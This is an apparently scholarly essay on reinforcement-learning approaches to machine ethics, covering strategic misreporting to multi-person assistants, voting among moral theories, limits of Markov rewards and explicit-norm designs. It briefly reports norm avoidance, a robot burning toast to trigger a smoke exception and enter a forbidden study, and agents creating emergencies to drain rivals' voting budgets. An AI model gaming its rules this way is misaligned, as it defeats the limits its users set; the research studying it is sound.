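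The cake example has a more basic flaw. Alice and Bob expect a total of 54 from the bet, but it always yields 30, because one of them gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing. Splitting the cake would have yielded 40. They agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Critch and Russell assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and suggest that later work should help them share information first. That would prevent some of these bets, but it would not help someone who predicts badly through no fault of their own, such as a relative with a failing memory. That person's wishes would count for less each time the agent learned something.

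### Why people exaggerate

A robot that combines preferences also gives people a reason to misreport them. In the example above, Sam gets half the table if everyone is honest, which is worth 6 to him. If he convinces the robot that everything matters five times as much to him as it really does, he gets the whole table, which is worth 10.

The same thing can happen when the robot learns from behaviour. Suppose Ruth likes the kitchen at 18 degrees and Sam likes it at 22. Each sets the thermostat for a while, and the robot then keeps the room at the average, 20. If Sam sets it to 26 instead, the average is 22, which is what he wants. Ruth can respond by setting it to 10, which brings the average down to 18. If the dial stops at 30, Sam will then turn it all the way up, and the robot will keep the room at 20 again, having learned from two settings that neither person actually wants.

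Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, describe this as an assistance game with several people, each of whom privately knows their own reward function. The robot maximises the sum of the rewards, but each person maximises only their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. They studied a common method of learning from demonstrations that reproduces the average features of the behaviour it has seen. With N demonstrators, a strategic person should come as close as possible to

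N × (the features they want) − (the total of everyone else's features)

For Sam, this is 2 × 22 − 18 = 26. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so designers cannot rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

Misleading the robot does not always help, though. In a grid experiment from an earlier version of the work, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the second person did best by demonstrating honestly when their tastes overlapped with the first person's, and did better by misleading the robot when they didn't overlap.

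A better learning algorithm cannot entirely remove people's incentive to misreport their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if people may have any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a person for misreporting. Gibbard also proved that if a rule involving chance always gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must be a random mixture of rules that let one person choose from a menu and rules that allow only two outcomes.

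This applies to the robot no matter how well its observation function models exaggeration, because the theorem covers any process that turns what people do into an outcome. It also gives Ruth a reason to prefer the single-teacher option from 2016, since a sole teacher is a dictator in Gibbard's sense and has nothing to gain by misleading the robot. However, the theorem shows only that someone could gain by lying in some situations, not that people will often lie. The person who could gain may not know enough about the others to do so.

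Economists often get around the theorem by charging people for the effect their reports have on others. But *Perceptions and Truth* (2013) cites a proof that payment schemes that make honesty everyone's best strategy and always pick the most valuable outcome cannot in general also balance their budget. A family is also unlikely to want a robot that charges Sam for his dinner.

### Demonstrations with consequences

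Fickinger and colleagues found a way round the theorem that needs no money. When people demonstrate by doing real work, a misleading demonstration leaves them with worse results. They suppose that person i chooses a demonstration to maximise

β × (reward from the demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot then does)

where β measures how much the demonstration itself matters. For a single choice with rewards that are whole numbers from 0 to M, a person who demonstrates anything but their favourite loses at least β and can gain at most M from the robot's response. If β is greater than M, honesty is therefore best whatever the others do.

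The thermostat example requires much less than that. Suppose Sam has to sit in the kitchen while he demonstrates, and his discomfort each hour is the number of degrees by which the room differs from 22. Each degree he exaggerates adds one degree of discomfort for as long as the demonstration lasts, but moves the robot's average by only half a degree. He has no reason to exaggerate if the demonstration lasts at least half as long as the robot's turn. With ten people, a tenth of the robot's turn would be enough, since each person has less influence on the average.

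Smaller consequences also encourage honest voting. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for her second and third choices respectively. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice gets her 0.4. But if each voter also receives the option they vote for, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the tactical vote is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a voter can gain by voting tactically in one third of all possible sets of utilities when votes have no direct consequences, and in one ninth when the vote and the outcome matter equally.

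Fickinger and colleagues use Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as their real-world example. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the sender.

Even honest demonstrations may give the robot too little information. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Each person demonstrates their favourite, which is worth 0.6 to the two of them combined, so the robot doesn't learn that the middle option is worth 0.8. This problem doesn't arise with one person, because the robot only needs to learn that person's favourite.

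To learn more, the robot can let people act in turn and reward each person only for options they have not chosen before, so that they work down their list of preferences. It gives more points to options chosen earlier, then picks its own action at random in proportion to the points. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with M options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what this method achieves. For 100 options, that factor is about 21, ignoring constants. Picking an option blindly could be worse by a factor of 100, so the method's guarantee is better but still poor.

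### When moral theories disagree

Moral theories can conflict even when the agent serves one person. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives an agent several theories, each with a credence, the probability that it is correct. Each theory has its own reward function, which the paper calls choice-worthiness. The designer might base the credences on personal belief or on a survey of the people affected.

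The simplest policy multiplies each theory's rewards by the agent's credence in that theory and adds the results. The agent in Cake or Death handles its uncertainty this way. The policy has the same problem with scales that arises when combining Ruth's and Sam's rewards. A utilitarian theory might count people harmed, while a theory based on duties might forbid lying whatever the result. Nobody knows how many harms equal one lie, and if one theory's rewards are measured in units a million times smaller, its numbers will be a million times larger and will dominate the sum.

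Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns. They tried two voting systems based on this idea.

In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory. Each agent has a fixed budget per episode, which it spends on votes for or against actions. Votes are weighted by the credence in the agent's theory, and the action with the highest total wins. Each agent learns to get as much as it can for its own theory.

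Variance voting leaves no room for tactics. It calculates how good each action is according to each theory, rescales these values, and picks the action with the highest

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) ÷ σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the theory assigns to action a in state s, and μᵢ(s) is the average of those values over all actions in that state. The divisor σᵢ measures how much the theory's values vary between actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A designer can do this with theories because a computer can calculate their values directly, whereas Ruth and Sam would have to report theirs.

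The experiments use small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. The table gives the values for three versions.

| Version | Action | Utilitarian value | Duty-based value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | Divert the trolley into one person | −1 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
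| | Push a large man in front of it | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | The two classic actions | as above | as above |
| | Cause a catastrophe | −300 | −10 |

In the classic version, Nash voting followed whichever theory had the higher credence, regardless of X, because each representative had nothing to save for and spent its whole budget on its favourite action. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, without knowing how many people would be at risk in the second, the representatives held back some of their budget if little was at stake in the first. Variance voting responded to X even with one dilemma. This depends on σᵢ covering dilemmas with different numbers of people. If it covered only a single choice between two actions, dividing by it would make both theories' preferences equally strong, and credence alone would decide.

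In the double version, the natural compromise is to divert the trolley into two people. Nash voting almost never chose this, because the stronger side could always get its own favourite option. It occasionally chose the compromise when the representatives had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it usually didn't. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. If we apply its formula to this one decision with X = 5, it diverts the trolley for any utilitarian credence between 25% and 75%.

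In the doomsday version, the catastrophe option distorts variance voting even though neither theory ever favours it. With X = 5 and the choice treated as a single decision, the agent diverts the trolley if its utilitarian credence is above 50%, but adding the catastrophe raises that threshold to 89%. The value of −300 widens the range of utilitarian values so much that, after normalization, the difference between one death and five nearly disappears. The same fault let Sam win the table when the robot gained access to a shredder. Nash voting was unaffected.

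The designer could delete the catastrophe from the list of actions, since both theories reject it, but Ecoffet and Lehman say it is not obvious how to do this in more complex cases. Some fault of this kind is likely because, by Arrow's theorem, a deterministic voting system that is not a dictatorship cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options instead, but they have no proof, and training with Nash voting was often unstable. They also worry that a representative might learn to create emergencies that force its rivals to use up their voting budgets.

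The 2016 agent would learn which moral theory is correct, but their agent does not. They trained it across a wide range of credences in the theories, so the designer can change the credences later without retraining, but the agent never revises them. To learn which theory is correct, it would need an observation that is more likely under one theory than another, and it is hard to say what that would be unless the theory is about what people want.

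Ecoffet and Lehman also consider that a common scale may exist but be hard to find. Researchers could then ask experts to put numbers on the options, or infer the scale from what experts recommend when they are unsure which theory is right. With that scale, the agent could go back to a weighted sum, which would be immune to the doomsday problem. But experts who disagree about ethics may also disagree about the scale, and the designer would have to decide how to combine their answers.

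## Whether a reward function can express ethics

Even if experts agreed on a common scale for every moral theory, some moral requirements might not fit on any scale. Abel and colleagues claimed in 2016 that reinforcement learning is general enough for ethics because a designer can assign a number to each action in each situation. This claim holds only if such numbers can express what morality requires. The designer also needs to know what the numbers should express, and the 2016 paper mostly assumes that they should express people's preferences.

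### A requirement that no reward captures

Suppose Ruth keeps letters in the kitchen and the study. Her robot can sort each room's letters by date or by subject, and she is happy with either system as long as both rooms use the same one. The robot sorts each room once, with no discounting, and its reward depends only on the room it is in (the state) and the system it uses there (the action). We write k for the rewards in the kitchen and s for those in the study.

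| Kitchen | Study | Acceptable to Ruth | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Date | Yes | k(date) + s(date) |
| Subject | Subject | Yes | k(subject) + s(subject) |
| Date | Subject | No | k(date) + s(subject) |
| Subject | Date | No | k(subject) + s(date) |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to the same amount as the totals for the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones.

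*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such failures are possible for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. The proof covers every Markov reward, meaning a reward function that depends only on the current step. The paper also gives algorithms that find a suitable reward function in polynomial time if one exists, and report when none does. Littman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Abel, also worked on the proof.

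*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states exactly when a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward. The designer must be able to list the permitted actions for each state separately, and any policy that always picks from these lists must be acceptable. Ruth's requirement does not meet this condition because what she permits in the study depends on what the robot did in the kitchen.

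A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can always write a reward function for it, giving 0 for the action the policy prescribes in each state and −1 for any other action. For example, the robot could sort by date in every room, and Ruth would be satisfied. But if she had already sorted the kitchen by subject, the robot would still sort the study by date, and the two rooms would not match.

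Under the same condition, no reward function can make a fair lottery the only optimal policy. If it is optimal to toss a coin to choose between ironing Ruth's shirt and Sam's, then always ironing Ruth's is optimal too.

Rewards also cannot distinguish policies that differ only in situations the agent never reaches, as an example in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) illustrates. Suppose one robot would read Ruth's diary if she left it open and another would not, but she never leaves it open. The two robots collect the same reward, although most people would trust the second more.

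### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, regard failures like the last one as a reason not to define goals by behaviour. They start instead from preferences between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a Markov reward captures these preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

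- completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good;
- transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C;
- independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better;
- continuity: if A is best, C is worst and B is in between, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B;
- temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

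The value of a history h with step t in front of it is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The first four conditions are the standard ones for expected utility. They already guarantee a utility function over whole histories, and the fifth allows the designer to break that function into a reward for each step. But γ can vary from step to step here, whereas the 2016 model has a single discount factor, so it needs stricter conditions than these.

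An absolute ban on killing violates continuity. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for saving Ruth a minute and −1,000,000 for causing a death. It will accept any risk of death below about one in a million to save her that minute. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never removes it. This may not be a serious fault, since people who drive to a restaurant also accept a small risk of killing someone.

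Promises violate the fifth condition. Suppose filing Ruth's papers is worth 1 and leaving them unfiled is worth 0, but leaving them unfiled after promising to file them is worth −5. The promise raises the difference between filing and not filing from 1 to 6, so γ for the promise would have to be 6, but it cannot exceed 1.

### Adding history to the state

The designer can solve both the promise problem and the sorting problem by recording the relevant past in the state. If the study has one state for "kitchen sorted by date" and another for "kitchen sorted by subject", the robot can earn a reward of 1 for matching the kitchen and 0 otherwise.

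Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that this repair is demanding in general, and that the 2016 model needs it too. Their example is structured like the case of a robot that carries meals from the kitchen through the hall to the study, then returns through the hall to the kitchen. In the hall, the correct turn depends on where the robot has just been. If the state records only "hall", then for any reward function, some optimal policy always takes the same turn there.

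In the long run, any such policy breaks the norms at least half the time, whereas Arnold and colleagues say it breaks them half the time. A robot that always turns towards the kitchen never delivers a meal, and one that always turns towards the study delivers the first meal and then keeps going back in. A robot that turns towards the study with probability x obeys the norms on a long-run fraction 2x(1 − x) of its trips through the hall. This fraction is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals one half.

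A POMDP policy already depends on the history of observations, so the robot may remember where it came from. But it has no reason to use that memory unless its reward depends on where it came from.

Adding one fact to the state is enough to fix the hall example, but to cover every conceivable norm, the state would have to contain the robot's whole history. With ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, and the robot would never be in the same state twice. It could then apply nothing it learned in one situation to another, unless something told it which situations are morally alike. Arnold and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning does not supply that information, so somebody has to decide which parts of the past matter before the robot starts to learn.

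### Norms that nobody wrote down

They also object that a reward function learned from behaviour leaves its norms implicit. They argue that people judge an agent by its intentions, its reasons, the norms it follows and what it would have done in other circumstances. Calling a nurse for someone in pain and holding their hand are different behaviours that can fulfil the same norm. A robot that has only copied the behaviour may know what to do without being able to explain why.

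An agent that learns norms by watching others can learn bad ones. In a simulated shop, a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for being caught stealing is 100. Ignoring a small penalty for time, buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of being caught. When p is below 0.3, stealing is worth more than buying, and a second agent that learns by watching the first will learn to shoplift. Nobody can read the norm it has learned, so correcting it is difficult.

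Wu and Lin, who trained the milk-fetching robot on simulated human behaviour, claimed to avoid these problems. Their method needs examples from people pursuing many different goals, so one bad habit has less influence, which helps if most people behave well. To handle norms that depend on time, they proposed updating the human examples as new ones arrive. This deals with norms that change over the years, but the robot in the hall needs to follow a fixed norm under which the right move depends on the robot's last one.

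How strongly the objection applies to the 2016 model depends on how the designer represents the candidate utility functions. If there are ten, each with a written description, an auditor can read the robot's probability for each and ask which evidence changed it. If each candidate is a neural network with millions of parameters, the auditor learns very little from the probabilities. Abel and colleagues listed interpretability as an open problem in 2016. They suggested that the agent could describe the consequences it predicts and how it values them, but they knew of no algorithm that could put this into words concisely.

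### Designs that keep the rules explicit

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which the agent maximises reward only among the actions that best satisfy explicit norms. On a three-by-three grid with two goals, an ordinary learner heads for the nearer one. If a norm forbids that goal, the hybrid agent goes to the other, even if the forbidden goal has a higher reward. They also rejected the 2016 paper's claim that rule-based systems cannot learn norms. They argued that a program could infer a logical rule from examples of people obeying and breaking it, though they conceded that this remains hard.

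Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate the task from the ethics completely. The agent solves

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

where V^π is how well policy π does the task and ρ(π) is true if the policy is moral. One version of ρ gives zero probability to every transition into a forbidden state. Another limits the expected penalty for neglected duties.

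Because ρ applies to whole policies, it can express Ruth's requirement about the two rooms. The designer can require the robot to sort by date equally often in both. This excludes the two unacceptable policies and is a linear constraint, so standard optimisation software can handle it. The constraint would also permit a robot that tosses a separate coin in each room, but one of the two acceptable policies always does the task at least as well as that robot.

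This design also shows how much value is lost by following the rule. If the best plan for clearing up is worth 10 and the best plan that leaves Ruth's letters unopened is worth 8, following the rule loses 2. Svegliato and colleagues call the largest such loss, over all starting states, the price of morality. If no policy satisfies the rule, the solver reports that instead of returning a policy that breaks it. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and needed less time with this approach than when they changed the decision-making model directly.

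However, the agent doesn't learn any ethics. The developer can model the task as a POMDP, so the robot can be unsure where the letters are, but the moral rule is fixed beforehand. The robot therefore has no way to learn that Ruth doesn't mind it opening her bills, if that is the case.

The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* learns its rules. It delivers parcels across a narrow bridge, where it may meet people or see them fall into the water. Its rules have the form "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them in", and they are ranked by priority in case they conflict. When the agent makes a mistake, a moral judge, such as a group of stakeholders, names the reason it overlooked, and the agent adds a rule. Separate modules then carry out the obligations, for example by blocking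 forbidden moves.

Each action therefore has a reason that people can inspect, and a learned rule applies wherever the same morally relevant facts occur. But the agent learns from corrections rather than by weighing possibilities. If it has no rule about drowning, it leaves the first drowning person in the water and continues its delivery. A POMDP agent that gave even a modest probability to a duty of rescue could ask about it beforehand, or rescue the person in case the duty was real. The thesis discusses the criticism that the reason-based approach neglects consequences and their probabilities.

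In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) assigns the norms to advisers that represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. A reinforcement learner pursues the task while the advisers argue about which norms apply. For example, one may propose an exception to a speed limit, and another may explain why the exception doesn't hold. People can inspect the whole argument, and another algorithm extracts such arguments from data, so engineers don't have to write them all by hand.

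This system can learn its task in an unfamiliar environment and learn when a norm has exceptions. But disagreement among advisers is different from uncertainty about which of them is right. The system doesn't assign an explicit probability to each norm, so it can't directly calculate whether asking the user a question would be worthwhile.

Explicit norms also create a new way to cheat, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Suppose Ruth's robot must stay out of her study while she works, unless it smells smoke. The robot could burn some toast so that it's allowed in to finish cleaning. The thesis defines this problem and tests ways to reduce it. Norm avoidance resembles an agent changing what people want to make its own actions acceptable, so writing the rule down doesn't by itself remove the incentive to manipulate.

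### Duties inside the hidden utility function

Defenders of the 2016 model can reply that the hidden utility function may contain duties, since a reward can attach to an action as well as to its result. If the robot loses 10 units of reward whenever it reads a private letter, and none when Sam reads one, it will not read one letter to stop Sam from reading two. Many duties work this way, which partly answers the common objection that rewards commit a designer to judging actions only by their consequences.

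Other researchers have used rewards for duty-based ethics. In their review of the field, Vishwanath and colleagues classed twelve papers as duty-based and eleven as consequentialist, although they counted any paper that encodes social norms and then optimises a utility function as duty-based. It is still disputed whether this approach is enough for a real theory of duty, and a Belgian research project, *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical AI*, set out to investigate the question.

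The hidden-utility agent can also be unsure whether a duty exists. Suppose moving Ruth's letters is worth 1, but carries a penalty L if she has a right to have them left alone. If the robot assigns that right a probability q, moving the letters has an expected value of 1 − qL. With L = 50, the robot moves them only if q is below 0.02. Its caution depends on how likely the right is, which would not be the case with a fixed rule or no rule at all. If it is unsure whether she has the right, it can also ask her.

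But the reply works only for duties of finite weight. If L is infinite, any q above zero stops the robot, however far-fetched the duty. A robot that considers every absolute prohibition anyone has proposed, and gives each a tiny probability, will hardly be able to act. The designer can avoid this by making L finite, but then the duty is no longer absolute. Alternatively, the designer can put the few rules that must never be overridden in a constraint like ρ and let the robot learn the rest. That combination looks more promising than either design alone, provided the rules in the constraint are beyond doubt.

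### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

A reward function that perfectly captured Ruth's preferences could still be the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are morally acceptable. If Ruth wants the robot to read Sam's letters aloud to her, it should refuse, even though her preference is clear and consistent.

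Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, apply the objection about common measure directly to reward functions. Completeness requires that we can compare any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, or abstract values such as happiness and justice. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values may not be comparable in this way.

Uncertainty about the utility function does not let a POMDP agent represent options that can't be ranked. Suppose someone can't rank a career in music against one in law, and a slightly higher salary in law doesn't settle the matter. The careers are not exactly equal for her, because then the higher salary would make law better. A POMDP agent can be unsure which career is better for her, but each of its candidate utility functions either ranks one above the other or makes them exactly equal. It therefore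 treats the question as having an answer it hasn't found yet.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For a household helper, one standard might be to keep Sam's letters private, whatever Ruth wants.

The 2016 model can accommodate much of this. Its hidden function could be based on the norms of a good household helper, and examples of people keeping or breaking those norms would be evidence about that function. A helper's role also includes doing what people want within limits, so the robot would still have to learn their preferences. Negotiating the norms would also bring back familiar problems, since the people negotiating may exaggerate or have unequal power.

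This defence changes what counts as evidence, though. Ruth's sincere answer is strong evidence of u if u is her preference function, but if u is the standard for a good helper, her answer may show only what she would like that standard to be. The designer then needs an observation function that connects people's words and actions to a norm they may not share. This difficulty doesn't arise in the 2016 examples because the companion always tells the truth about what is ethical.

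Abel has since become more cautious about rewards. In 2024, he and his colleagues still considered reinforcement learning a good basis for a general science of agents, but they treated the idea that reward can express every goal as a hypothesis with limits. They recommended staying open to other ways of describing goals, of which preferences are only one.

### How machine ethics received the model

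Few researchers have adopted the 2016 model in full. Vishwanath and colleagues listed two POMDP papers out of a total that they give as 48 in their account of the selection and 62 in their introduction. One is about artificial agents with virtues, and the other is about agents that follow social norms in interactive stories. The hidden part of the state in a POMDP need not be the correct ethical standard, so there may be even fewer learners like the 2016 agent.

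The count is also incomplete, because the reference list includes Armstrong's 2015 paper and the critique by Arnold and colleagues but not the 2016 paper. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that a review of such a scattered field is unlikely to be exhaustive. They also found that research teams rarely test their agents on the same tasks and usually compare them with agents that have no ethics, so there is little evidence on whether a POMDP would have done better than the more popular methods.

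Researchers who cite the 2016 paper often use only part of it. Svegliato and colleagues cite it for the difficulty of using logic in complex systems, then propose a design in which the developer supplies the ethics. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite it as an example of programmers setting moral rewards by hand from their own intuitions. This fairly describes the numbers in Burning Room but leaves out the model's purpose, which is to let the agent learn which set of numbers is right.

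Rigley and colleagues propose taking rewards from models that experts already use. For a drone flying over a game reserve, they run a standard model of the animal populations with and without the drone's disturbance, and use the difference as the penalty. In their grid experiments, these rewards gave more consistent results than hand-set ones. But the programmer still has to make some moral judgements. To score how much an area needs a drone delivery of disaster aid, the researchers multiply predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage, assuming that all three are equally important. If an area's predicted deaths halve while its predicted damage doubles, its score stays the same.
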